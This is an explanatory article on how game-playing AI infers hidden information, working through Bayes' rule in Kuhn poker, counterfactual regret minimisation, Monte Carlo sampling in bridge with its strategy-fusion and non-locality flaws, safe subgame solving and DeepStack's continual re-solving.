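# How Game-Playing AI Infers What Its Opponent Is Hiding

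## Hidden information and how a belief about it is computed

In poker, players cannot see each other's cards. In Stratego, a board game between two armies of 40 pieces, each side sees where the enemy pieces stand but not which one is the general and which are bombs. In StarCraft, a real-time strategy computer game, a player sees only the ground near their own units and buildings. All three are *imperfect-information games*, in which some players know facts about the current position that others do not. Chess and Go are not, because both players can see the whole position.

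Programs have beaten professionals or champions at all three games. They differ in how they represent information about the hidden cards or units. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) describes a poker program of the same name that calculates with explicit probabilities for the hands each player might hold. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program with a separate neural network that predicts the enemy pieces. Other programs consist of a network that takes in what the player has seen and outputs a move, with no component dedicated to predicting what is hidden. To find out whether such a network infers hidden facts anyway, researchers train *probes*, small models that try to predict a hidden fact from the network's internal activations.

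To judge any of these programs, we need to know what a correct guess would look like. That requires Bayes' rule and some terms from game theory. A three-card game is enough to illustrate both.

### Basic terms, in a game with three cards

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Harold Kuhn simplified poker enough to solve it completely. The pack contains only J, Q and K. Two players each ante one chip and draw a card, and the third card stays face down. The first player may check or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses the ante. After a check, the second player may also check or bet one chip, and if the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, which make thirty possible plays.

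Suppose the second player holds Q and the first player bets. The first player has J or K, but the second player cannot see which. These two positions form one *information set*, which consists of all the positions that a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) defines it using the player's own record of actions and observations. Two positions are in the same information set exactly when the player's record is the same in both. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player.

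The *public state* is everything all players can see. Here it is only the fact that the first player bet; in ordinary poker it is the bets and the face-up cards. Kovařík and colleagues call a fact public only if each player learns it in a way that makes it obvious that the others learned it too, as when someone lays a card face up on the table. Players can then ignore every position that conflicts with the public state, and can count on their opponents to ignore the same ones.

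A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule giving the probability of each action for each information set. Every decision in Kuhn poker is between two actions, so six numbers fully describe a player's policy. The probabilities matter because a player who bets only with K reveals the card with every bet.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Kuhn found that the first player has a family of equilibrium policies. In each, the first player opens by betting J (a bluff) with some probability *a* between 0 and 1/3, betting K with probability 3*a*, and never betting Q. The second player has a single equilibrium policy, which after a check always bets K and bets J one third of the time. Under equilibrium play the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, apparently because they must act first.

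*Exploitability* is how much a policy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against the opponent that best counters it. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) tests deliberately bad Kuhn poker players, including one that folds to every bet. An opponent who bets every hand wins one chip per hand from that player, while an equilibrium policy wins only about 0.14. Low exploitability therefore shows that a policy is safe, but indicates little about how much it wins from weak players.

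Many programs in this field learn their policies by *self-play*, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself.

A *belief* is a probability distribution over the hidden facts, given what a player has observed and an assumed policy for the opponent. The assumed policy is easy to overlook in this definition, but it largely determines the belief. The related poker term *range* means the probability distribution over the hands a player may hold, given the public actions so far.

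### Bayes' rule for a hidden hand

Before the opponent acts, each hidden hand *h* has some prior probability. The opponent then takes an action *x*. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hand:

$$P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(h)\,\pi(x \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,\pi(x \mid h')}$$

Here π(*x* | *h*) is the probability that the assumed policy assigns to action *x* when the opponent holds *h* in the current public state. The posterior for each hand is proportional to its prior times the probability of the observed action with that hand under the assumed policy. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After several actions, the prior is multiplied by one such probability for each action the opponent took.

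A player's own action probabilities don't affect the relative probabilities of the hands an opponent might hold. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) gives the full probability of a poker hand playing out as it did, and the player's own action probabilities are a common factor in it. This is because the player cannot see the opponent's cards and so must act the same way whatever they are.

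Now back to the second player, who holds Q and faces a bet. The opponent's card is J or K, each with prior probability 1/2. In equilibrium the opponent bets J with probability *a* and K with probability 3*a*, so the two weights are *a*/2 and 3*a*/2, and the posterior for J is 1/4. The unknown *a* cancels. (It has to be above zero. If *a* = 0 the first player never bets at all, and Bayes' rule asks for zero divided by zero.)

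A call with Q wins two chips against J, the opponent's ante and bet, and loses two against K. If the second player believes there is a 1/4 chance of J, a call is worth 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1 on average. A fold loses the ante, which is also −1, so the two choices are worth the same. This is true only when the first player makes one bluff for every three honest bets. If the first player bluffed less often, the second player would do better to fold Q every time, and if more often, to call every time.

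The probability that the bettor holds J is also 1/4 when the first player checks Q and then faces a bet. The second player's policy bets J one third of the time and K always, so the odds of J to K are again one to three.

The ratio depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn also solved versions in which the bet and ante differ. If the bet is half the ante, the second player always bets with K after a check but bluffs with J only one time in five, and the posterior for J drops to 1/6. When the bet is small, the caller risks less relative to the pot, so the bettor should bluff less often.

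All of this assumed an equilibrium opponent. With other assumptions, the same bet, seen by the same player with the same card, supports quite different beliefs:

| Assumed policy of the bettor | Bets J | Bets K | Belief that the card is J | Value of calling | Value of folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | *a* | 3*a* | 1/4 | −1 | −1 |
| Never bluffs | never | always | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Always bets | always | always | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |

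Calling loses an extra chip against an opponent who never bluffs. If the opponent instead bets with every card, the bet carries no information, so the belief stays at the prior and calling saves a whole chip. The correct belief about a hidden card therefore depends on the opponent's policy as well as the betting, and a test of whether a program has the right belief must first specify whose policy the belief assumes.

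It also matters who holds the belief. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works an example in which the first player always checks J and Q and checks K two thirds of the time. After a check the weights are 1, 1 and 2/3, which rescale to 0.375 for J, 0.375 for Q and 0.25 for K. That is the first player's range, as an outside observer who sees no cards would compute it. A second player who holds Q can strike Q from the list, and is left with 0.6 for J and 0.4 for K. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls the outside observer's version the public belief state and the player's version the private one. (The assumed policy in the example is not an equilibrium policy, incidentally. It bets K a third of the time and never bluffs, where equilibrium would require a bluff with J one time in nine. Bayes'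 rule works just as well with a bad policy as with a good one.)

### Where the assumed policy comes from

One source is the opponent's past behaviour. *Bayesian Poker* (Korb, Nicholson and Jitnah, 2013) describes a program from the 1990s that played five-card stud, in which each player has one card face down and four face up. The program sorted hands into 17 types, and for each betting round it kept a table of how often the opponent bet or raised, and how often they passed or called, with each type. It combined the table with the face-up cards to estimate the probability that the opponent held each type of hand, and from that its own probability of winning. It clearly beat a test opponent that used the same betting rules but worked out its chances from the visible cards alone, which is decent evidence that the inference from betting helped, although the better human players still beat the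 Bayesian program. Korb and colleagues admit that the program could fill in its tables only from hands that reached a showdown, which skewed them because players do not fold at random.

Southey and colleagues deal with folded hands by summing over all the cards the opponent could have held, and they treat the opponent's policy as another unknown with its own probability distribution. In Kuhn poker, suppose the second player initially thinks the opponent is equally likely to be the type who never bluffs or the type who always bets. A bet is then evidence about the opponent's type as well as their card. The player who always bets does so twice as often as the one who bets only K, so after a bet the odds are two to one in favour of the habitual bettor. The belief in J is therefore 1/3, rather than the 1/4 obtained by averaging the two beliefs in the table, 0 and 1/2. At 1/3, a call is worth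 −2/3, which is better than a fold. Southey and colleagues had to assume that the opponent's policy stays fixed while these beliefs are updated, an assumption they call unrealistic.

A program facing an unfamiliar opponent has no history of that opponent's play. It can assume equilibrium play instead, but computing the equilibrium is circular. As Moravčík and colleagues explain, what an opponent's action reveals depends on what the opponent believes about the program's cards, which in turn depends on what the program's actions reveal. The standard solution is to start with arbitrary policies for both players and repeatedly adjust each in response to the other.

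*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* in 2007, approximates an equilibrium by self-play. Both players start with equal probabilities for all actions. In each round the algorithm visits every information set and calculates the *regret* for each action, which is how much more the player would have won by always taking that action there than by following the current policy. The calculation uses *counterfactual values*, the values a player would expect at a public state with a given hand, had that player tried to reach it. The algorithm multiplies each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that point, and adds the result to a running total. In the next round, actions with positive totals get probabilities in proportion to those totals,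 and the rest get zero. If no total is positive, all actions get equal probabilities. The policy can change sharply from round to round, but its average over all rounds approaches equilibrium in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the average regret after *T* rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*, and that once it falls below ε for both players, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average policies.

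In the first round, a second player who holds Q and faces a bet knows that the opponent bets J and K equally often. Calling is therefore worth 0 on average and folding is worth −1, so the player's current strategy of choosing each half the time is worth −1/2. The regret for calling is +1/2, multiplied by 1/6 because the second player draws Q one time in three and the opponent bets half the time. In the second round, the second player always calls with Q. Bluffing with J now loses money, so the regret for bluffing falls in later rounds and the opponent bluffs less often, which makes calling less attractive.

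This calculation depends on a belief about the opponent's card, since a call was worth 0 only because J and K were equally likely given the bet. CFR computes that likelihood by weighting each position in the information set by the probability that chance and the opponent's current policy lead there. Rescaled to add up to 1, those weights are the posterior from Bayes' rule. CFR's final output is a table of action probabilities, which does not include this belief. Anyone with the opponent's table can recompute it, but players don't need it to look up moves in their own table. It is much harder to determine whether something similar holds for neural networks, which have no table to inspect.

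CFR scaled well. Zinkevich and colleagues ran it on a simplified form of limit Texas hold'em (the variant with fixed bet sizes) that grouped similar hands but still had more than 10¹² game states. After two billion rounds, the resulting policy could lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand within the simplified game. A later version, CFR+, resets negative regret totals to zero after every round, so an action that did badly early on can quickly be chosen again. Researchers used CFR+ to essentially solve the full two-player limit game, which has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). CFR with this reset is still the main method for solving large imperfect-information games, according to Li and Huang's *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026). They add that much of its practical speed comes from updating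 the two players in turn rather than simultaneously, and that nobody has fully explained why this helps so much.

### How much each game hides

Updating a belief with Bayes' rule takes one multiplication for each hidden possibility. In Kuhn poker, the opponent's card has only two possibilities. In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards from a 52-card deck, which makes 1,326 possible hands. Seeing their own two cards lets a player narrow the opponent's possible hands to 1,225, and the first three face-up cards reduce that to 1,081. A computer can update a list of that length in far less than a thousandth of a second.

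The size of a game does not determine how much information it hides. Two-player no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which Moravčík and colleagues compare with about 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. Nearly all of that size comes from the many possible sequences of bets and face-up cards, which both players can see. What one player doesn't know about the other always fits in a list of 1,326 numbers.

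Stratego has far more possibilities to consider. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible arrangements above 10³³. Bayes' rule still applies, but the sum in its denominator now has more than 10³³ terms. At a billion terms per second, computing it would take about two million times the age of the universe. The list gets shorter during play, because a piece that moves cannot be a bomb or the flag, and a battle reveals both pieces involved, but in the opening and middle game it is still far too long to sum over. Sokota and colleagues point out that the most successful earlier methods, which reason from public information, need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so the methods that worked for hold'em do not work here. The Chinese card game *dou dizhu* also has a very large number of possible deals, more than 3 × 10²⁴.

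In StarCraft, it is hard even to say what to count. The hidden facts include the number, types, locations and damage of the opponent's units, and what the opponent is building or researching. Unit positions vary almost continuously. All of this can change during play, unlike a poker hand or the type of a Stratego piece, so a player's knowledge goes out of date. If a scout saw six enemy units a minute ago, the player still knows little about how many there are now.

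In StarCraft, the opponent's actions can be hidden too, because a player sees only those within sight of their own units. In poker every bet is public, and in Stratego every move is, so an observer can always apply Bayes' rule to the observed action. An exact belief in StarCraft would have to sum over all the actions the opponent might have taken out of sight, weighted by how likely each was under the assumed policy.

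## Why a correct belief is not enough to choose a good move

Bayes' rule gives a player the probability of each hidden hand, but the player must still choose a move. Chess and Go programs find strong moves when they can see the whole position, so a card-playing program could (1) infer the hidden cards, (2) find the best move for each possibility as if all the cards were face up, and (3) play the move that does best on average. This works well in some games, but it has faults that better inference in step 1 cannot fix, and in poker they are serious.

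### Averaging over sampled deals

Researchers call this method *determinization*, because each guess at the hidden cards turns the game into one with nothing hidden. When the program draws its guesses at random, they also call it *perfect-information Monte Carlo sampling* (PIMC).

Its best-known use is in bridge, where two pairs of partners compete to win *tricks*, rounds in which each of the four players plays one card. One player, the declarer, has contracted to win a certain number of tricks, and plays both their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up. The declarer sees 26 cards, and the other 26 can be split between the opponents in about ten million ways. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2001) describes a program that usually samples 50 of them. For each sampled deal and each card it could play, the program calculates how the rest of the hand would go if all four players could see all the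 cards. It then adds up each card's scores across the deals and plays the card with the highest total.

GIB's beliefs enter through the choice of deals. The program throws out any deal in which its own bidding rules would not have produced the bids that the players actually made. It then weights the remaining deals by the cards played so far. Suppose that West did not play the king, and that in 80% of the cases where West holds it, this would be a mistake. Ginsberg takes this as odds of four to one that West doesn't have the king. (Strictly, if West never makes that mistake, the factor is five: a West without the king fails to play it every time, and a West with it one time in five.)

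GIB solved 100 of 180 bridge problems in a commercial test set, while an older program, Bridge Baron, solved 33. In 1998 GIB joined 34 of the world's best card players in a contest of hard problems and finished twelfth. According to Ginsberg, every competitive bridge program then switched to search.

### Strategy fusion

Ian Frank and David Basin identified two faults in the method in 1998. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) explains both and points out that neither goes away however many deals the program samples.

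*Strategy fusion* is the mistake of planning a different move for each sampled deal when the player, who cannot tell the deals apart, will have to make the same move in all of them. In an example of Ginsberg's, the declarer needs to know which opponent holds a missing queen, and each is equally likely to have it:

```
Declarer to move
├── Safe line: succeeds wherever the queen is
└── Wait, then guess
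    ├── Play West for the queen: succeeds only if West has it
    └── Play East for the queen: succeeds only if East has it
```

The queen's location is known in every sampled deal, so the search always plays correctly after waiting. It scores waiting as a certain success, the same as the safe line, and GIB chooses between the two at random. A real declarer who waits will guess wrong half the time. If the safe line failed in even one deal out of a hundred, GIB would always choose to wait, and its chance of success would drop from 99% to 50%. The belief about the queen was correct, but step 2 wrongly let the declarer use knowledge that a real declarer will not have.

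The method also never recommends a play whose purpose is to find out where a card is, because the calculation assumes that the program will have this information on the next turn anyway. Strategy fusion does no harm, though, when there is no better move. If the safe line always failed, waiting would be the right move, and the program would only overestimate how often it works.

The cost in bridge depends on the deals. On a set of textbook problems, Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, found that Monte Carlo sampling solved 66%, against more than 95% for one of their own algorithms. But problem-setters like positions where a clever line combines several chances, and ordinary deals contain fewer of them. Ginsberg later gave GIB's declarer a method that keeps track of the set of deals in which each line succeeds. Long and colleagues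 report that this gained only 0.1 IMPs per deal. (An IMP is a unit of bridge scoring, and by Ginsberg's figures an expert is about 1.5 IMPs per deal better than an average club player.)

Another remedy is information-set Monte Carlo tree search. *MAPLE* (2026) describes it as building a single search tree whose nodes stand for information sets, rather than a separate tree for each sampled deal. This reduces strategy fusion but doesn't guarantee good play. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) tested such a search in gin rummy against a fixed rule-based expert that ignores the opponent's hidden hand. The search never won more than 26% of games, while a version that could see the hidden cards won 85%. The version that couldn't see them dealt the unseen cards uniformly at random and inferred nothing from the opponent's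 play, so part of the gap may come from poor beliefs rather than from the search.

### Non-locality

In chess, the value of a position depends only on what can happen afterward. With hidden information, it can also depend on moves the opponent rejected earlier. Frank and Basin called this *non-locality*.

Long and colleagues illustrate this problem with a game that has two possible worlds, where only the opponent knows which is real. The opponent has a move that wins at once in world 1 but loses at once in world 2, so in world 2 the opponent makes a different move and the player gets a turn. A player who gets a turn must therefore be in world 2, but PIMC gives the two worlds equal weight and moves at random.

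Better inference would solve that problem. If the player assumes a sensible opponent and applies Bayes' rule, all the probability goes to world 2. But this corrects only the belief about the current position, and when the search looks ahead, it still lets the opponent see everything in each sampled deal. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of a poker player with two kings. If the search covers only positions in which the player holds two kings, the simulated opponent in effect knows about them. An opponent who can see the cards never falls for a bluff, so bluffing gains nothing in such a search. Kubíček and Lisý conclude that a sound search has to include every position consistent with the public state, including those in which the player holds other cards.

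GIB has the same limitation. Ginsberg notes that human experts often avoid bids that would tell the opponents too much, and that GIB's calculation does not include the benefit of withholding this information.

### When averaging works anyway

One well-known AI textbook objected that the method can recommend a course of action that "no sane person would follow". Long and colleagues accept the theoretical criticism, but they wanted to know why programs that use the method play so well. They generated small artificial games in which they could adjust three properties, and had PIMC play each one against an equilibrium policy computed with CFR:

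- *Leaf correlation* is the probability that the last move makes no difference to the result.
- *Bias* is how strongly the game favours one player.
- The *disambiguation factor* is how quickly play reveals hidden information.

PIMC did worst when leaf correlation was low. Long and colleagues think this is because the search can nearly always find a winning choice later in each sampled deal, so early moves seem not to matter. Bias had a small effect. PIMC's results improved drastically as the disambiguation factor approached its maximum, because almost all the hidden information was soon revealed.

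They then measured the same properties in two real card games, skat and hearts. Leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and the number of possible deals shrank quickly because each play reveals a card. Based on the artificial games with similar properties, they predicted that PIMC would lose only about 0.1 points per game against equilibrium play in skat, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. Poker is very different because a bet reveals no card directly. In Kuhn poker, PIMC in the second seat won 0.056 chips per hand from an equilibrium opponent, the most possible, but lost 0.166 per hand to the opponent that best countered it.

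Long and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested how badly such an opponent could hurt PIMC in larger games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) provides some evidence from *Legends of Code and Magic*, a collectible card game with about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden states at the start of a battle. Rubin found that the three properties favour PIMC there. An agent that searched sampled worlds beat the competition's champion, ByteRL, in 51.35% of 10,000 games, while the same network without search won only 26.8%. Rubin then trained attackers to beat each agent. The attackers won about 90% of games against ByteRL, which doesn't search, and 62% and 69% against two versions of the search agent. Search made the agent harder to exploit, but it still lost most games against the attackers.

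Rubin's search is also less exposed to strategy fusion than GIB's. It plans a whole turn and scores that same plan in every sampled world, so it cannot pick different moves for different worlds within the turn. The agent also won more often when it had better beliefs about the opponent's deck. In unofficial games against ByteRL, it won 50.5% when it assumed all possible opposing decks were equally likely, 56.6% when it based its guess on another program's choices, and 59.6% when it knew the deck.

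### A coin toss that a belief cannot settle

The errors described so far came from a poor belief or from a search that used information the players would not have. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a game in which a player can avoid both problems and still lose.

A fair coin is flipped, and only Player 1 sees how it lands. Player 1 can sell the coin, which on average earns 50 cents if it landed Heads and costs 50 cents if it landed Tails. Or Player 1 can play it, and then Player 2 guesses how it landed. Player 1 pays Player 2 a dollar if the guess is right and receives a dollar if it is wrong.

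Suppose Player 1 plays equally often whether the coin is Heads or Tails. The decision to play then gives Player 2 no information about the coin, and the correct belief is 50/50. Either guess, or any mixture of the two, is worth zero on average. The three-step argument therefore implies that Player 2's choice doesn't matter.

It makes a great deal of difference once Player 1 knows Player 2's policy and adapts to it:

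| How often Player 2 guesses Heads | Player 1's best choice with Heads | Player 1's best choice with Tails | Player 1's average gain (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Sell: 0.50 | Play: 1 | 0.75 |
| Half the time | Sell: 0.50 | Play: 0 | 0.25 |
| A quarter of the time | Either: 0.50 | Either: −0.50 | 0 |
| Never | Play: 1 | Sell: −0.50 | 0.25 |

More generally, if Player 2 guesses Heads with probability *q*, playing the coin is worth 1 − 2*q* to Player 1 with Heads and 2*q* − 1 with Tails. Player 1 takes whichever option is better for each side of the coin, so the average gain is

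$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0.5,\;1-2q)+\tfrac{1}{2}\max(-0.5,\;2q-1)=\left|q-\tfrac{1}{4}\right|$$

Player 2 breaks even only by guessing Heads exactly a quarter of the time.

That quarter comes from the payoff for selling, which is outside the guessing game. If selling earns *s* with Heads and loses *s* with Tails, Player 2 must guess Heads with probability (1 − *s*)/2. Brown and Sandholm also swap the payoffs, so that selling earns money with Tails and loses it with Heads. Player 2 should then guess Heads three quarters of the time, although the 50/50 belief and the payoffs for guessing are the same as before. The second player with Q in Kuhn poker has a similar problem, because the equilibrium belief makes calling and folding equally good and so doesn't determine how often to call.

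Player 2 cannot simply update the belief when Player 1 adapts, because the belief depends on an assumed policy for Player 1. Player 2 would guess Tails if it knew that Player 1 now played only with Tails, but in any single round the decision to play looks the same under the old policy and the new one.

This matters for poker programs because many of them use *subgame solving*. They compute a rough policy for the whole game in advance, which Brown and Sandholm call a *blueprint*, and later compute a finer policy for the part that play reaches. The most intuitive way to do this is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far, compute beliefs from it with Bayes' rule, and solve the rest of the game as if those beliefs were certain to be right. Brown and Sandholm call this *unsafe subgame solving*.

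In their example, the blueprint has Player 1 play the coin three quarters of the time when it lands Heads and half the time when it lands Tails. So when Player 1 plays, the probability of Heads is 3/5, and unsafe solving makes Player 2 guess Heads every time. Player 1 can then gain an average of 75 cents by always selling the coin when it lands Heads and always playing it when it lands Tails. Against Player 2's deliberately poor blueprint policy, Player 1 could have gained only 50 cents.

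Unsafe solving often works in practice, but it offers no guarantee against making the policy much more exploitable. Brown and Sandholm tried it on nine combinations of simplified hold'em games and blueprints, and in eight of them it made the policy much less exploitable than the blueprint. In the remaining one, exploitability rose from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced bet at the start of a hand).

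To find the right proportions in the coin game, Player 2 needs to know what Player 1 could have earned by selling with Heads and with Tails. A sound method for poker likewise has to track what the opponent could have gained elsewhere with each possible hand. Moravčík and colleagues explain that DeepStack therefore stores a counterfactual value for each of these hands and uses those values when it re-solves.

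## Two-player poker programs: DeepStack and Libratus

Keeping a list of counterfactual values for the opponent's hands began as a way to save memory. Solving two-player limit hold'em with the methods of 2013 would have taken hundreds of terabytes. In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) wanted to compute the policy for a late part of a game, discard it, and compute it again if play got there. Checkers programs can do this easily, but in poker the recomputed policy has to fit with the rest of the player's policy. Burch and colleagues therefore kept a short summary of the discarded policy, made up of the player's own range at the start of that part of the game and the counterfactual value of each hand the opponent might hold there. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) counts this method, *safe re-solving*, among the core building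 blocks of many modern search algorithms. DeepStack and Libratus both use it.

### Recovering a policy from the opponent's values

Burch and colleagues explain the method with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which A secretly picks a throw before B picks one. In equilibrium, both players pick each throw a third of the time. Suppose B discards its policy and later recomputes it, assuming that A picks each throw equally often. Every reply is then worth 0 on average, so a solver may return "always rock". A can then win every time by switching to paper, much as Player 1 could profit in the coin game by adapting to Player 2.

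Under the discarded policy, A's expected value was 0 with every throw, and B can use those three zeros instead. Let B play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Then A earns *s* − *p* with rock, *r* − *s* with paper and *p* − *r* with scissors. To keep all three from exceeding 0, B needs *s* ≤ *p*, *p* ≤ *r* and *r* ≤ *s*, which is possible only if the probabilities are equal. B therefore recovers the right policy, one third each, without knowing how often A picks each throw.

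Poker involves too many inequalities to solve by hand, so the program solves a modified game called a *gadget game*. The opponent first receives a hand and then makes a choice that doesn't exist in real poker. They can *terminate*, which ends the game and pays them the stored counterfactual value for that hand, or *follow*, which leads into the part of the game the program is re-solving. The program's own hand comes from its stored range. CFR then computes policies for both players, including the opponent's choices to follow or terminate.

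The opponent can always get the stored value by terminating, and the program can prevent the opponent from getting more by playing its old policy. In a solution, therefore, no hand earns more than its stored value by following. Burch and colleagues prove that a new policy with this property leaves the program no more exploitable than the old one did.

The choice between following and terminating also produces a range for the opponent. Suppose B's first policy in the rock-paper-scissors example is "always rock". Following with paper is worth 1 to A, which beats the stored 0, so in the next round of CFR A always follows with paper. Following with scissors is worth −1, so A terminates. B now faces mostly paper and has to play less rock, which changes the throws that A follows with. These adjustments continue until the average policy settles at a third for each throw. At every step, A's range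 consists of the throws that do well against B's current policy. The range therefore represents the opponents most dangerous to B, and it is computed without observing A's play.

### How DeepStack plays a hand

In hold'em, players bet after getting their two private cards. They bet again after three cards are dealt face up (the flop), after a fourth (the turn), and after a fifth (the river).

Burch and colleagues' method starts from an existing policy, but no program can store a complete policy for no-limit hold'em. Moravčík and colleagues avoid this problem by re-solving at every decision, which they call *continual re-solving*. DeepStack uses each new policy for a single action, saves what it needs for the next re-solve, and discards the rest.

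DeepStack saves two lists, each with an entry for every possible pair of private cards. One is its own range, and the other gives the opponent's counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold. At the start of each deal, all the entries in the range are equal, and the opponent's values come from a computation done beforehand. When DeepStack has to act, it builds a gadget game from the two lists, the pot and the face-up cards, and runs at least 1,000 rounds of CFR on it. This produces action probabilities for every hand DeepStack could hold. DeepStack uses its actual cards only at the end, when it looks up the probabilities for those cards and draws an action at random according to them.

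Three rules keep the lists up to date:

- **DeepStack acts.** It updates its own range with Bayes' rule, using the probability that the new policy gave to this action with each hand. It replaces the opponent's values with those that the re-solve computed for the position after the action.
- **A new card appears face up.** It removes from its own range all the hands that contain the card, and takes the opponent's values that the last re-solve computed for that card.
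- **The opponent acts.** It changes neither list.

DeepStack keeps a range for itself even though it knows its own cards, because the opponent doesn't know them and the opponent's best response to a bet depends on every hand DeepStack might hold. The range is what an observer who knew DeepStack's policy could infer about its hand.

The rule for the opponent's action is more surprising, because a bet is evidence about the bettor's cards. Korb and colleagues' Bayesian program used that evidence, but DeepStack keeps no opponent range between these decisions, so it has no range for the bet to update. It doesn't need one because its list contains, for each hand, the value of the *best* action that the opponent had available.

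Suppose that with a certain hand the opponent can earn 5 chips by checking and 3 by betting, so the list contains 5 for that hand. If the opponent bets, then in the next gadget game they can cho​ose, with that hand, between 5 for terminating and about 3 for following. The opponent terminates, and the hand drops out of the range that DeepStack prepares for. In effect, the re-solve rules out the hand because a sensible opponent would have checked with it. This requires only a comparison of values, with no record of how often people bet with such hands.

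The new policy might let this hand earn more than 3 after the bet, though not more than 5. Moravčík and colleagues prove that this doesn't make DeepStack more exploitable, because an opponent who could have earned 5 by checking gains nothing by betting. The stored values measure how much a hand can earn, not how likely the opponent is to hold it, so a pair of aces has a high value in most positions even when the opponent is unlikely to have it.

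This method protects DeepStack against opponents who play unexpectedly. A program that infers a range from an assumed policy rules out any hand that the policy would never play with the observed bet. If the opponent holds such a hand anyway, the program has no defence prepared. DeepStack limits what the opponent can earn with every hand, however the opponent played it up to that point. It can also respond to a bet of any size, because each re-solve starts from the actual pot. However, DeepStack uses the same policy against everyone, so it doesn't learn to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

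To save time, DeepStack makes an exception for its first action in each betting round, where the computation is largest. CFR can need many iterations to work out which hands the opponent should follow with, so DeepStack reuses an estimate of the opponent's range from its last re-solve in the previous round. If the opponent has already acted in the new round, the gadget game deals the opponent a hand from a distribution that is 90% the estimate and 10% uniform. This preserves the guarantee because every hand remains possible. If DeepStack acts first, the gadget game instead forces the opponent, with probability 90%, to follow with a hand drawn from the estimate. This is faster still, but it loses the guarantee when the estimate is wrong.

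### A value network that takes ranges as input

DeepStack can re-solve to the end of the hand only from the turn onward. Before the turn, it looks ahead to the end of the current betting round and uses a neural network to estimate what happens afterward.

Because of non-locality, DeepStack's network takes both players' ranges as input, along with the pot size and the face-up cards. (Later programs such as ReBeL call this combination a public belief state.) The value of holding two kings after the turn, for example, depends on how often the opponent gets there with two aces, so the network cannot give each position a single value as a chess network can. Instead, it outputs a counterfactual value for each hand of each player. The ranges change in every iteration of CFR, so DeepStack must rerun the network each time. It keeps almost no information about the opponent's range between decisions,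 but it calculates with explicit ranges for both players throughout each decision.

To train the network, Moravčík and colleagues generated 10 million random situations just after the turn card and solved each with CFR, which took more than 175 years of processor-core time. They then used this network to help solve a million situations just after the flop, and trained a second network on the results. The training ranges had to include some that were not sensible, because CFR goes through many strange policies before it reaches a good one. So they generated ranges by repeatedly splitting the hands into a weaker and a stronger half and dividing the probability between the halves at random.

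For each player, the network receives one probability for each of 1,000 groups of similar hands, rather than one for each individual hand. In *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Hopner and Loza Mencía (2018) tested how much accuracy this grouping loses. On new situations, a network with grouped hands had an average error of 0.030, compared with 0.014 for one that received all 1,326 probabilities and the face-up cards directly. Most of the difference seems to come from the grouping itself, since converting correct values into group averages and back produced an error of 0.026 even without a network. Hopner and Loza Mencía had only 300,000 solved situations, so the gap may be different with DeepStack's 10 million.

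The network reduces the game that DeepStack must re-solve at the start of a hand from more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. DeepStack also considers only a few actions: folding, calling, two or three bet sizes, and betting everything. This reduces the game to about 10⁷ decision points, which a single graphics card could solve in under five seconds.

### How good DeepStack's policy is

Moravčík and colleagues prove a bound on DeepStack's exploitability. If the network's error is less than ε and each re-solve uses *T* rounds of CFR, then

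$$\text{exploitability} < k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. A sufficiently accurate network and enough computation would therefore bring the policy as close to equilibrium as anyone liked. A more detailed version of the theorem shows that both error terms grow in proportion to the number of re-solves in a hand, because each re-solve inherits the errors of the one before.

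The version of DeepStack that played considered only a few bet sizes, which is enough to void the theorem's bound. It also stored the values that the opponent's computed policy would earn, whereas the theorem requires the values that the best counter-policy would earn. This substitution had no theoretical justification, but it worked as well or better in tests.

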